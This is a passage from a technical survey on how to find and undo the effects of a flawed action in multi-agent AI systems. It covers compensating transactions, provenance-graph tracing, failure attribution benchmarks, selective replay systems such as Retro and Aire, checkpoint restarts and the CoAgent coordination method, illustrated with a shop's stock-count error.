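The results differ, so the compensation isn't atomic. If R requires only that reservations never exceed the number of seats, the actual result is acceptable, though perhaps not to the customer who wanted 3 seats, or to the airline if that customer has booked with a competitor. The choice of R therefore determines whose losses count. A stricter R could require the airline to offer the free seats to everyone it had refused since T, and the compensation would then include contacting them.

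Korth and colleagues suggest a general design for a compensating transaction C that undoes a transaction T. C reads the log to see whether any other transaction depends on T. If none does, C only has to undo T. Otherwise, C must then also restore any important condition that undoing T has broken. The log therefore needs to record what each transaction did, what it read, and the values it changed. The theory also implies that a system should show unfinished results only to types of transaction that meet the conditions, and make the others wait.

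These conditions are hard to check for agents. An ordinary program follows fixed rules, so a designer can see that a deposit adds the same amount to any balance. Anything in a language model's context can change its decision, including a number that seems irrelevant to its task. The exact criterion is also less informative for agents, because it requires only that some history end in the same state. A sales agent that read the right stock figure might still, on an unusual run, have accepted 300 orders, but that possibility is a poor reason to call the 300 orders correct. It is safer to assume that any agent that read the mistaken value may have relied on it, unless its action would clearly have been the same at any value.

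### Compensations for the stock-count example

The theory applies to the stock-count example if only the excess of 1,080 units is treated as T and the true delivery as a separate, correct entry. C then subtracts 1,080 units.

The catalogue agent's correction meets the exact criterion. Changing a description and subtracting from a stock count give the same result in either order, so the correction survives even if the description and the count are in the same record. The sales agent's subtractions for each order also commute with C, so the record ends at the correct shortfall of −180. The sales agent's decision to accept the last 180 orders for immediate delivery does not commute with C, because it depended on the number in the record. The same is true of the purchasing agent's cancellation and the planning agent's note.

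Each compensation below also needs a safeguard against running twice.

| Original action | Compensation | Safeguard against repeats | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent recorded 1,200 units | Subtract 1,080 | Link the correction to the delivery number and apply it once | Agents that read 1,200 may still have it in their contexts |
| Purchasing agent cancelled 500 units | Ask the supplier to reinstate the order | Use the original order number | A delay, a higher price or a refusal |
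| Sales agent accepted 300 orders | Keep 120, and reschedule or cancel and refund the other 180 | Check each order's status first | Late deliveries, or customers who could have bought elsewhere |
| Messaging agent sent 300 confirmations | Send a correction to 180 customers | Record each correction under its order number | Customers have already read the first email and may have made plans |
| Planning agent wrote "overstocked" | Replace the note with a correction | Replace that particular note instead of adding another | Decisions that other agents made after reading it |

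The usual reverse order of a saga would be a poor choice here. It would correct the stock figure last, so the sales agent could keep accepting orders against the wrong number. It would also send corrections to customers before the shop knew which orders it could fill. Reverse order works well when each compensation only removes its own step, but these compensations need information from one another.

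The shop should first correct the stock record and the planning note to prevent further mistakes, then contact the supplier before dealing with the 180 orders. A reasonable R for this shop is that every open order has goods in the shop or on the way. Rescheduling the 180 orders meets this condition if the supplier reinstates the 500 units. If the supplier refuses and no one else can provide the goods, the shop has to cancel and refund the orders, which brings the stock record from −180 to 0. The messaging agent can't be sure its correction is right until the shop has rescheduled or cancelled the orders.

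## How can a system find everything that rests on the flawed action?

The shop in the stock-count example could make its repairs only because it already knew which agents had relied on the 1,200. A real system has to work that out from its records. Once someone has identified the flawed action, a program can start there and follow the links forward, if the records show the inputs to each action. It will miss any dependent action whose link was not recorded.

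### Provenance graphs

A *provenance graph* is a network that shows the inputs to each piece of work. Each *node* is one item, such as a stored memory, a tool call, a tool's result, a conclusion or a final answer. Each *edge* is an arrow from one item to another that used it. In the stock-count example, arrows run from the entry of 1,200 units to the orders, and from each order to its confirmation email.

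*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* defines ten kinds of edge. One joins a piece of evidence to the conclusion that cites it, for example, and another joins a memory to a summary made from it. The forward trace starts at the step that wrote a faulty memory, or at the memory itself if no recorded step wrote it. The program marks every item that an arrow from the start reaches, then every item that arrows from those items reach, and stops when it finds nothing new. If there are several faulty memories, it combines the results:

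A₀ = ⋃ Reach(r(m)), for every m in F

Here F is the set of faulty memories, r(m) is the starting point for memory m, and A₀ is the set of items that may be affected.

The trace does not follow edges that record only that one step came after another, because agents do a lot of unrelated work in sequence and a later step may not depend on an earlier one. The catalogue agent edited the description after the wrong stock entry, but it would have made the same edit at any stock level. If the trace followed the order of events, it would mark everything that happened after the mistake, and the repair would be little better than restoring an old backup. Timing can only rule actions out, since an action that finished before the mistake can't depend on it.

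Deciding what counts as using an item is harder. If the system draws an edge for everything an agent reads, the description edit may become a dependent because the stock figure is in the same record. Drawing edges only for the evidence an agent cites excludes the edit. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* uses citations, requiring the agent to list the identifiers of the items it used for each conclusion or plan. But a language model may fail to list something that influenced it. Logging every read would miss fewer dependents but produce more false alarms. Tracking each field separately, as some databases do, would remove some of these.

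### Independent support

An item that the trace reaches may still be correct. For example, a conclusion might cite both the faulty memory and a tool result that shows the same thing. The conclusion then has *independent support* and can stay.

Databases have long handled a similar problem with an algorithm called Delete and Rederive, which keeps stored query results up to date. Suppose a database stores a list of towns that people can reach by train from London, and one line closes. The algorithm first deletes every town with a route that used the line, then restores those that still have another route from London. It deletes first because two towns may still be connected to each other but no longer to London. If it checked them one at a time without deleting them first, each could keep the other on the list.

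*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* avoids the same circularity by accepting support only from items the trace did not reach. A conclusion, plan or answer is kept if it cites at least one such item as evidence. A user's request doesn't count, because it prompts a step without confirming anything. In one customer-support case, an agent had changed a refund window from 30 days to 45 while updating a summary. The trace reached 21 items, including five memories. One of those memories was the faulty summary, and the other four had independent support and stayed in use.

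The check is lenient. A travel plan that sets both a destination and a budget passes if one unaffected source supports the destination, even if the budget came from the faulty memory. The check also accepts any memory as evidence unless someone has diagnosed it as faulty.

In the stock-count example, tracing and support give the following results, assuming that the graph uses citations or field-level reads.

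| Item | Does the trace reach it? | Independent support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description edit | No | Not needed | Excluded from the repair |
| 300 orders | Yes | The delivery note, for 120 units | 120 keep their support and 180 lose it |
| 300 confirmations | Yes, through the orders | The order behind each email | 120 are true and 180 are false |
| Cancelled supplier order | Yes | None | Needs repair |
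| "Overstocked" note | Yes | None | Needs repair |

To arrive at 120, the system has to count each unit in the delivery as support for only one order. A yes-or-no check would get the orders wrong. The sales agent cited only the stock figure, so a check of its citations would reject all 300 orders. If the system linked the delivery note to the orders, the note would support any one of them, so a check that took them one at a time would keep all 300.

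### Dependency-guided rollback repair

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* combines tracing and support checks in a method called *dependency-guided rollback repair*. It has five stages:

1. Build the provenance graph from the agent's records.
2. Trace forward from the faulty memories.
3. Check which of the items reached have independent support.
4. Apply fixed rules to delete the faulty memories, disable certain unsupported memories derived from them, invalidate unsupported steps and select the steps to rerun.
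5. Rerun the selected steps with the repaired memory and produce a new answer.

The main experiment used 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases, each with at least one planted fault. Each fault was a corrupted value, an outdated record that should have been removed, a record about another user, or a summary that no longer matched its sources. In the strongest competing method, *LLM-judge repair*, a language model read the failed run and decided what to delete and redo. Every method used GPT-4o and was told which memories were faulty.

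Recurrence was measured by loading the repaired memory into a fresh agent and asking it the last question again. The table also includes a version of dependency-guided repair that reran nearly the whole task. The table's last row is the share of cases repaired multiplied by the share of those repairs that lasted.

| | Dependency-guided repair | LLM-judge repair | Dependency-guided repair with broad rerun |
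|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer after repair | 85.3% | 77.3% | 84.0% |
| Repaired cases that failed again | 26.6% | 12.1% | 7.1% |
| Model calls per case | 5.7 | 9.8 | 24.0 |
| Correct both times | About 63% | About 68% | About 78% |

Dependency-guided repair corrected more answers than the judge with 41.8% fewer model calls, but fewer of its repairs lasted. It is the better choice if only the current answer matters. If other agents will keep using the same memory, a lasting repair matters more, and the broad rerun may justify about four times as many calls.

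Outdated records caused 25 of the 34 recurrences. The method gave a correct answer in 32 of the 34 cases with this fault, but 25 of those 32 failed again. One possible reason is that the repair deleted the old value without always storing the new one. The repaired agent could still find the new value in the conversation, but the fresh agent had only the stored memory.

The recurrence result also depends on the model. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, 9.1% of dependency-guided repairs failed again, compared with 10.8% of the judge's repairs. With Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 6.1% and 19.6%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the higher recurrence with GPT-4o may not reflect a general weakness of tracing.

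A second experiment used 50 procedural tasks adapted from an existing memory benchmark, most of them with several planted faults. Dependency-guided repair corrected 68.0% of the answers, against 54.0% for the next best method. Of its repairs, 5.9% failed again.

The F1 score for identifying affected conclusions measures how well a method finds affected items more directly than these success rates do. It penalises both misses and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. In the main experiment, the judge, which reads the run, scored 0.946, much higher than the 0.566 for dependency-guided repair, which follows the graph. In the adapted tasks, dependency-guided repair did better, scoring 0.669 to the judge's 0.369.

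The experiment also provides little evidence about cleaning up memories derived from a faulty one. In the main experiment, the method considered 143 such memories, of which 141 had independent support, and disabled none. Without the support check, the share of correct answers rose slightly to 88.0%, but the method lost 1.4% of the sound memories.

### Tracing across several agents

These experiments repaired the work of one agent at a time. In a team, the graph also needs edges between agents.

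*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a design for controlling agents and the information they share, links the agents' tasks in a dependency graph. When a task fails, the system finds the tasks that depend on it and tells the affected agents to stop, retry or replan. It can also roll back the affected part of the work. In the paper's example, one agent collects data for a shared dashboard while another summarises it. If the collection times out, the system warns the second agent, which might otherwise publish a misleading summary.

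This works best for obvious failures such as timeouts. The intake agent's task appeared to succeed, and 1,200 is a valid number, so nothing would have triggered a warning until someone found the mistake. A graph of whole tasks also can't separate the 120 good orders from the other 180 if the sales agent accepted them all in one task.

*Dittany* (2026), a repair method for teams of agents, tracks which unfinished tasks must receive a repaired result. This can prevent an agent from finishing its work with the old value, but an agent that has already acted on that value may need to compensate for its action.

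*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that traces beliefs instead of tasks. It stores each belief with the evidence and earlier beliefs that justify it. An agent that shares a belief also shares references to this justification, and the receiving agent fetches any earlier beliefs it lacks before accepting the new one. This keeps the links that are lost when a sub-agent returns only a summary.

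In their example, a network fault leads an agent to believe that Database-3 has crashed. The agent shuts the database down and records a second belief, that Database-3 is being replaced and all traffic should go to Database-1. If an operator only restarts the database, the agent still holds both beliefs and shuts it down again. The system therefore has to remove the false belief, p, and everything derived from it:

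B′ = B − ({p} ∪ Desc(p))

B is the set of active beliefs, and Desc(p) contains every belief that has p anywhere in its chain of justifications. If a removed belief also had a sound justification, the system tries to derive it again from that justification alone and restores it if a verifier accepts the result. This is closer to Delete and Rederive than the lenient check in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* is, because a belief with one sound source is restored only if that source still justifies it. Rechecking the belief requires another model call, and the verifier can make mistakes.

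He and Yu prove that, after the rollback, every active belief either does not depend on p or has a new justification without it. The proof assumes the system recorded the justifications correctly. In a simulation with five agents managing 100 services, restoring only the services led to an average of 6.4 further faults per failure, because the agents kept repeating the mistaken shutdown. Removing the false beliefs as well reduced the average to 0.15. These figures come from a single recorded run, so they illustrate the idea but don't reliably estimate its effect.

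### Dependents that a trace misses

A trace can follow only the links that a system has recorded or can infer. The system records no link if an agent reads the stock figure through an unlogged shell command, or if an employee mentions the figure in a message to another agent. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* requires the agent program to record its own memory reads, conclusions and actions, and does not try to reconstruct missing links from ordinary text logs.

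Other methods do infer links from text. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) looks for distinctive numbers, identifiers and quoted phrases that recur in different steps, and for records of one agent handing work to another. A search for "1,200" might find the purchasing agent's reason for cancelling the supplier order. It would not find the planning agent's note, which says "overstocked" without giving a number.

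Dependency-guided repair has a similar weakness, even after the trace has found a dependent. It disables an unsupported derived memory only if the memory still contains a number, identifier, date or status term that came from the fault. Under this rule, the "overstocked" note would probably stay active, and later agents could keep acting on it.

A language model can recognise a paraphrase that text matching would miss. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) asks a model which earlier event each event depends on, and keeps every link the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. These links are plausible guesses. A lower threshold would find more real dependents but also mark more sound work for repair.

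An organisation usually cannot trace dependents in other organisations' systems. After the purchasing agent cancelled 500 units, the supplier may have sold them to someone else or reduced its own order from a manufacturer. The shop's graph ends with the cancellation message. The shop can tell the supplier about the mistake, but only the supplier can trace what happened next.

A system can therefore claim to have repaired all the dependents it found, but not all that exist. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, points out that recovery is harder to demonstrate than an attack. One successful path proves that an attack works, but a recovery must address every place where the harmful influence could become active again. The survey finds little evidence on repairing dependents, or on whether repairs last once agents resume learning from their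 work. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also lists recovery that accounts for dependencies as an open challenge.

### Finding the flawed action

A forward trace needs a starting point, and finding it automatically, a task called *failure attribution*, is still unreliable. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the main benchmark, Who&When, with logs from 127 multi-agent systems. A method has to identify the agent responsible for a failure and the decisive step, the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that identifying the agent is easier, because a method that picks the wrong step can still get the agent right if the same agent took both steps.

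The method in *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) identified the right agent in 57.6% of Who&When's failures and the right step in 29.4%. By November 2026, Luo and colleagues had raised step accuracy to between 45% and 47%, depending on the language model, though they gave the model the correct answer to each task. Their method was less accurate on *LongRCA Bench* (2026), which contains 1,140 failures with an average of 156 steps. They did not supply the answers in that test.

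| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all 184 failures, answers supplied | Luo and colleagues | 65–70% | 45–47% |
| Who&When, 126 failures of automatically designed teams | Guo and colleagues | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Who&When, 58 failures of hand-designed teams | Guo and colleagues | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| LongRCA Bench, 1,140 long runs | Luo and colleagues | 52% | 22–24% |
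| Who&When Pro, 811 runs of one system with planted errors | Guo and colleagues | 84.0% | 80.9% |

The high score in the last row is a poor guide to performance on ordinary failures. *ReCast* (2026) describes how Who&When Pro's designers planted errors in successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. The decisive step is therefore known for certain, but a planted error can leave traces that a natural one would not. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that read each step's reasoning in isolation. It found the planted error in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the benchmark's systems. Guo and colleagues tested other systems and removed log fields that revealed the answer, including one that identified the planted step in 636 of the 811 runs, but subtler clues may remain. The other rows use natural failures, so they give a better idea of how often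 a repair would start in the right place.

Following links backward from a failure isn't enough to find its origin. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. An agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error passed into the final answer. The links lead back to the program, but the mistake began with the agent. Guo and colleagues therefore have a model check whether each agent used its source correctly. Adding these checks to the links raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in the four sets of runs they compared.

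A wrong starting point can make the repair both incomplete and excessive. If the shop blamed the sales agent instead of the intake agent, a forward trace would find the orders and emails but miss the cancelled supplier order and the "overstocked" note. If the shop blamed the delivery note, which was correct, it would discard the evidence that supports 120 of the orders. Luo and colleagues have not yet tested whether their attributions lead to better repairs.

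The stock-count mistake could be easier to find than the failures in these benchmarks. An employee who counts 120 units on the shelf knows which field is wrong and can look up which agent wrote it in the database log. Starting from a customer's complaint about a missing parcel would be harder, because the messaging, sales and intake agents all contributed to the false promise.

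## Can the mistake be removed without losing later good work?

Restoring a backup removes a mistake, but it also removes everything that happened after the backup. In the stock-count example, that would include the catalogue agent's correction and the 120 orders that the shop can fill. A restoration erases more good work the longer the mistake goes unnoticed.

There are two ways to remove a mistake and keep the later work. A system can go back to before the mistake, correct it and repeat the later work. This can fix mistakes that are weeks old, but it is hard with agents because a language model may not repeat its work in the same way. Alternatively, a system can leave the later work in place and change only the parts that the mistake affected. Agents can do this fairly well, but so far only while they are still working on the task.

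### Rewind, repair and replay

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an email system whose operator could undo a mistake, such as a faulty spam filter, without losing the mail that arrived afterwards. Recovery has three steps:

1. *Rewind:* the system restores all its stored data, including the operating system, from a snapshot taken before the mistake.
2. *Repair:* the operator fixes the problem, for example by correcting the filter. The operator can change anything, including the email software itself.
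3. *Replay:* the system repeats the email deliveries and user actions that followed the snapshot, this time on the repaired server.

Replay works because the log contains requests instead of results. A program between the users and the server records each request, such as "deliver this message to Anna", before the server processes it. Repeating the request sends Anna's message through the corrected filter, whereas copying back the old results would also reproduce the faulty filter's deletions.

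The requests also have to make sense on the repaired server. Email programs often identify a message by its position in a folder, and that position changes if the replay recovers an earlier message. "Delete message 52" could then delete the wrong one. The system therefore gives each message a permanent identifier and uses it in the log.

A log of agents' tool calls would often record the results of their decisions. Replaying "Cancel the order for 500 units" with the right stock figure would cancel the order again, because the call already contains the purchasing agent's decision. The shop would instead need to log the inputs to those decisions: the delivery note, the customers' requests and the agents' instructions. The agents would then have to make every decision again.

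### Output that people have already seen

After a replay, users may find that some of their messages have changed or disappeared. Brown and Patterson ignore most differences between the original run and the replay, because the repair is meant to remove the effects of the mistake. They deal only with differences in output that a user had already seen. The log usually stores a *hash* of this output, a short code that changes if the text does. If the hash differs after the replay, the system puts a message in the user's mailbox explaining what changed and why.

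Users may also have acted on what they saw. Suppose a user reads a message and deletes it, and the repair then changes the message's text. The system can't determine whether the user would still have deleted it, so it cancels the deletion and tells the user. It typically cancels only later actions that delete or overwrite something. This may leave the user with some unwanted messages, but it doesn't destroy anything the user might need.

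If the faulty server rejected a message and the sender received a final failure notice, the replay doesn't deliver the message, because the sender may have already passed on the information another way. To leave time for a repair, the server first sends a notice that it will keep trying, then typically waits four hours before sending the final failure notice.

Brown and Patterson measured the system's speed with simulated traffic from 10,000 users. They didn't test how well operators recovered from real mistakes. A 120-gigabyte disk could hold about three weeks of logs, but replay ran only 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic. At that rate, a week of equally heavy traffic would take more than five days to replay. During recovery, new mail has to wait, and users can read their mailboxes but not change them. Replaying everything is therefore practical only if someone notices the mistake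 quickly or the system is usually quiet.

### Repeating only the affected work

A system can save most of this time by rerunning only the actions whose inputs the repair has changed. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, which does this to repair a Linux computer after a break-in. Retro records which programs read and wrote which files, so it can trace dependents as with a provenance graph. It also checks each dependent and skips those whose inputs the repair hasn't changed.

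Suppose an attacker adds an account called Eve to the computer's password file. An administrator then adds an account for Alice, and Alice logs in. Retro restores the file to its state before the attack, which removes Eve's entry, and repeats the administrator's command. Alice's login read the password file, so a trace would mark it as dependent on the attack, but the login used only Alice's entry. Retro reruns the small function that looked up that entry, gets the same answer and leaves the rest of her session alone.

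This check can make a repair much smaller. After an attacker changed the administrator's password, Retro repaired 1 program run and 4 files with the check, but 430 program runs and 274 files without it. The check made no difference after an attack that replaced the computer's login program, because every later login had run the attacker's version.

Kim and colleagues also compared how Retro and Taser, an earlier system that relied on tracing alone, handled six attacks. When Taser followed every dependency, it undid legitimate work in all six. When it ignored the kinds of dependency that caused most false alarms, it missed part of the attack in four. Retro made neither error in any of the attacks.

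In the stock-count example, the check would keep the catalogue agent's correction even if the shop tracked the product record as a single item, because the repair did not change the description the agent read. The check could also separate the orders correctly if the sales agent were an ordinary program that tested before each order whether any units were left. After the repair, the result would still be yes for the first 120 orders but would change to no for the other 180.

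Rerunning an action can change details that were never wrong. Linux gives each new account a number, and with Eve's account gone, rerunning the administrator's command would have given Alice a different one. Retro would then have needed to rerun Alice's whole session. Kim and colleagues solved this by making Retro try her original number first. A repair system for agents could similarly keep an earlier choice, such as a courier or a delivery date, whenever it is still possible.

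Retro repaired all ten of the scenarios in the study. Its creators' summary counts six that needed no help from a person, but their case-by-case results show five:

| Help from a person | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | An attacker deleted a user's files |
| Confirm that Retro could skip a login session | 3 | An attacker guessed a weak password |
| Redo some work, or decide that it didn't matter | 2 | An attacker replaced the login program |

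Most of this help concerned connections to other computers, which Retro can't rerun on its own. A person has to decide whether to ignore the connection, send the data again or redo the work by hand. If the repair changes text a user has already seen on screen, Retro emails the user a comparison of the old and new versions.

Recording everything also slows the system and takes up disk space. Retro slowed a website for submitting conference papers by 35% and produced 4 gigabytes of logs a day, so a 2-terabyte disk could hold more than a year's worth. The heaviest workloads ran at about half their normal speed or less and would have filled the same disk in about two weeks. Once Retro deletes a log to make space, it can no longer undo the mistakes recorded there.

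### Repair across separate services

Retro can repair only one computer, but cooperating agents often use services that belong to different organisations. Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich (2013), in *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services*, extended selective rerunning to such services with a system called Aire. It has no central coordinator, because the organisations may not all trust the same one. Each service repairs its own records and then sends repair messages to the services it has dealt with. There are four kinds of message:

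- replace an earlier request with a corrected one
- delete an earlier request
- add a request that the sender should have made
- replace an earlier response with a corrected one

If a service is offline, the message waits while the other services continue their repairs. If a service needs to make a new request during its own repair, Aire treats the request as if it had timed out, which most programs can already handle, and repairs the result again when the real response arrives.

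A replacement response is more useful to a program than an explanatory email, because the program can rerun its work with the corrected value. In the stock-count example, the stock database could send a corrected figure of 120 to every program that had read 1,200. Each program could then find and correct whatever depended on its output, including programs the database has no record of. The shop could also ask the supplier's system to delete the cancellation of the 500 units. The supplier's system would then rerun its later work as if the cancellation had never arrived. But if the supplier had already shipped those units to someone else, its records would show goods reserved for the shop that were no longer in the warehouse.

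The services finish their repairs at different times, so some may be using corrected data while others still have the mistake. Chandra and colleagues argue that most web services can cope with this if each repair looks like an ordinary change by another user. For example, a program that reads a value of 1,200 and later reads 120 can treat the change as a normal update.

Some services need more protection. A lock service gives one program at a time the right to use a resource. If a repair gives that right to a second program before the first learns it has lost the right, both may act at once. A service that promises to keep every old version of a file can't delete the mistaken version. Chandra and colleagues suggest that it keep the old history and start a corrected branch beside it.

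With Aire, each service must also decide whether to accept a repair message, since an attacker could otherwise use these messages to rewrite the service's records. Aire can't repair a service that doesn't use it, so it alerts an administrator instead.

Chandra and colleagues report that Aire recovered from four realistic attacks and used 19–30% more processor time in one web application. They designed the attacks because they knew of no serious real attack that had spread between services in this way. The same approach can repair honest mistakes. *Automated intrusion recovery for web applications* (2013), a doctoral thesis on Aire and two related systems, explains that an administrator who has set something up wrongly only has to identify the request that caused the problem. If few later requests were affected, repair takes a fraction of the time the original work took.

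Chandra and colleagues also argue that the repairs will eventually reach every affected service and then stop, provided all the services are available. They reason that correcting one message can change only later messages, so the repair moves steadily towards the present. This depends on each program behaving the same way whenever it reruns with the same inputs, so Aire records any unpredictable values a program used and supplies them again during the repair.

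### Why replay is harder with agents

Aire's solution doesn't suit agents, because a model's recorded output may not fit the corrected input. Skipping the unaffected steps is also harder, because once the purchasing agent has read 1,200, that number is part of the input to each of its later steps. A check like Retro's would flag all of those inputs as changed, even for steps that had nothing to do with the stock.

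A system could compare the agent's tool calls instead. If the rerun agent made the same call as before, and nothing relevant outside the agent had changed, the system could reuse the recorded result. Retro does something similar when a rerun script starts the same program with the same inputs. But an agent might word an email or a search differently without changing its purpose, so the system would need a way to recognise equivalent calls.

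*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents behave differently after a restart. The researchers ran 347 tasks on each of five agent systems, restored a random checkpoint from each run and repeated the work that followed it. In 67.7% of the 1,735 runs, a repeat differed from the original in a way that could affect the result of the task. The new result isn't necessarily worse, but other agents may have already acted on the old one. All the runs used DeepSeek-v4, so the rate may differ for other models.

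Wu and colleagues identified four other problems with restarts, and a run could have more than one:

| Problem | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something that the agent needs | The agent remembers approving a file, but the file has returned to an unapproved version | 67.2% |
| Parts of the checkpoint come from different times | The agent's notes say that the tests passed, but its files are older than the fix it tested | 28.2% |
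| The outside world has changed | A saved mailing list includes someone who has since left the company | 11.4% |
| The agent acts differently | The agent tests a different random sample and misses a fault | 67.7% |
| The agent has no record of an outside effect | The agent requests a second access key while the first is still active | 2.3% |

In the first three examples, the agent relies on a check or a fact that no longer holds. It would be safer for a restarted agent to repeat important checks before acting on their results. Wu and colleagues also found many vague references in the agents' saved information, such as "now" and "current state", whose meaning can change after a restart. They recommend saving the actual time or version number instead.

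Larger checkpoints solve only some of these problems. E2B, one of the five systems, saves an entire virtual computer, including its files and running programs. It had neither of the first two problems in any run, but the other three still occurred because they don't depend on how much of the computer the checkpoint covers. Restarting several agents also risks a domino effect, in which rolling back one agent forces others to roll back too.

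The 2.3% figure probably understates the risk for agents that handle orders or payments, since few of the tasks had lasting effects on outside services. Wu and colleagues therefore tested 96 workflows that made a payment, sent a message or changed an outside resource. They interrupted each one between the action and the checkpoint that recorded it. When the agent acted first and saved its progress afterwards, it repeated the action after the restart in 90 of the 96 cases. When it saved its progress first, it wrongly treated the action as done in 93 cases and never performed it.

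Changing the order therefore can't solve the problem. Either the outside service has to recognise a repeated request, for example by its idempotency key, or the system has to keep a record of outside actions that survives a rollback.

### Repair in place

A system can avoid rewinding an agent by telling it what has changed and letting it correct its own work. Lyu and colleagues designed CoAgent to do this for timing faults, in which each agent reasons soundly but uses shared data at the wrong moment.

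Their main example is the Kubernetes case mentioned earlier. A faulty update had put the wrong software version on three services in a cluster. A repair agent listed the services, found the three faulty ones and began to fix them. Meanwhile, a release agent had to create a *canary* for one of the three, called geo. A canary is a copy of a service that receives a small share of real traffic to test a new release.

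The release agent read geo's software version before the repair agent had corrected it, so the canary received the faulty version too. The repair agent had made its list before the canary existed, so it didn't repair the canary. It noticed the canary in a final check but decided the canary was outside its task. The fault would have stayed hidden until the canary received real traffic.

The fault arose because the release agent read something the repair agent was about to change. If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have ended up with the right version. Giving each agent its own services to change wouldn't have helped, because the two agents never changed the same service.

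### How CoAgent keeps work in order

CoAgent lets agents work at the same time but makes the result match a fixed order, as if they had worked one after another. It chooses this order before they start and applies three rules:

- **Reading:** an agent sees the changes made by agents before it in the order, but not by those after it.
- **Notification:** if an agent changes something that an agent after it has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent. That agent decides whether the change matters and corrects any work that it affects.
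- **Writing:** if two changes arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes the later agent's change, applies the earlier agent's and then reapplies the later one.

For example, suppose a price is €100. The first agent in the order has to add €10, and the second has to raise the price by 10%, so the result should be €121. If the second agent acts first, the price goes to €110 and then to €120. CoAgent would return the price to €100, add €10 and then apply the 10% increase. It can skip these steps if the second agent sets the price to a fixed amount, because the first agent's change would not affect the result.

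CoAgent sends notifications in only one direction because two agents could otherwise keep correcting each other forever. Suppose x and y are both 8. One agent sets x to half of y while the other sets y to half of x, so both values become 4. If each agent learned of the other's change and tried again, both values would become 2, then 1, and so on. CoAgent uses a fixed order and notifies only the second agent. That agent then changes y to 2, the value it would have written if it had waited for the first agent to finish.

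In the canary case, the repair agent came first in the order. When it corrected geo, CoAgent notified the release agent, which read the version again and updated the canary. This took 6.4 seconds, and the rest of the release agent's work stayed in place. Lyu and colleagues compared this with four other ways of running the agents:

| Method | Total time | Was the canary correct? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 seconds | Yes |
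| Both at once, without coordination | 31.8 seconds | No |
| Locks, which make agents wait for data that others are using | 53.1 seconds | Yes |
| A check for conflicts at the end, with a restart if there are any | 63.7 seconds | Yes |
| CoAgent | 32.8 seconds | Yes |

With locks, the two agents ended up waiting for each other. The system had to stop the release agent, undo its work and start it again after the repair agent had finished. With a check at the end, the release agent completed its task, failed the check and had to discard about 32 seconds of work. In both cases the release agent repeated the whole task even though only the canary's software version was wrong.

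### How well it worked

Lyu and colleagues ran ten pairs of tasks ten times each. Five pairs involved office work, such as email and calendars, and five involved a Kubernetes cluster. CoAgent's share of correct results was within 5% of what the agents achieved by working one after another. It was 1.4 times as fast and used about 15% more *tokens*, the units of text that a language model processes.

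Without coordination, only 13% of the runs produced a correct result. Locks and end-of-task checks prevented most of these errors. However, work with locks was only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents one after another, and the checks made the work slower and used 83% more tokens.

The 13% figure shows that agents rarely notice conflicts between their tasks by themselves. It doesn't measure how often ordinary teams of agents fail, because Lyu and colleagues chose each pair of tasks so that the agents would conflict.

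In 5 of the 100 runs with CoAgent, an agent misjudged whether a notification affected its work. The experiment used an inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 flash, and Lyu and colleagues expect better models to make fewer of these errors. But each run involved only two agents, and even a low error rate could matter in a larger team. If agents independently misjudged 5% of notifications, a job with ten important notifications would have about a 40% chance of at least one error.

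### What CoAgent assumes

CoAgent guarantees a result that matches the fixed order only under three assumptions:

- Each agent would complete its task correctly if it worked alone, whichever agents had gone before it.
- Agents use only tools that declare what they read and change, and they deal with each notification before their next action.
- An agent that receives a notification judges it correctly and changes only the work that it affects.

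The second assumption rules out ordinary shell commands, because CoAgent can't determine in advance what a command will read or change. A separate agent therefore builds suitable tools when the working agents need them. In a test with 71 cluster tasks, it built 25 tools. Of these, 12 made changes, and the agent found a way to reverse each of those 12.

CoAgent has to prepare to reverse a change before making it, because the change may destroy the information needed to undo it. Before deleting a database, for instance, the tool saves a copy of the contents. Emails and payments can't be reversed, so CoAgent blocks them until every agent earlier in the order has committed its work.

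The stock-count mistake breaks the first assumption, so CoAgent would pass 1,200 on to the other agents as the correct value. CoAgent could still help if the intake agent noticed its error before committing. If the intake agent came first in the order and corrected the count to 120, CoAgent would notify each agent that had read the wrong figure. The sales agent could then withdraw 180 orders, and the planning agent could rewrite its note. The messaging agent would have nothing to correct, because CoAgent would hold back the emails until the intake agent committed.

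This protection ends when the agents commit, because CoAgent then deletes the information it saved for reversing their changes. It therefore can't repair a mistake that someone finds the next day.

Keeping the saved information for longer would not be enough. Suppose the intake agent's tool had saved the whole product record before changing the stock figure. Restoring that copy a day later would also erase the catalogue agent's correction. To preserve the correction, CoAgent would have to record every later change to the product, so that it could undo those changes first and reapply them afterwards.

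It would also need agents that could respond to its notifications. By the next day, the purchasing agent might have finished and stopped running. The shop could start a new agent and give it a record of what the purchasing agent had read and done, but the new one would have to work out which decisions depended on the 1,200. Lyu and colleagues tested only agents that were correcting their own recent work.

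## Which agent effects can be unwound?

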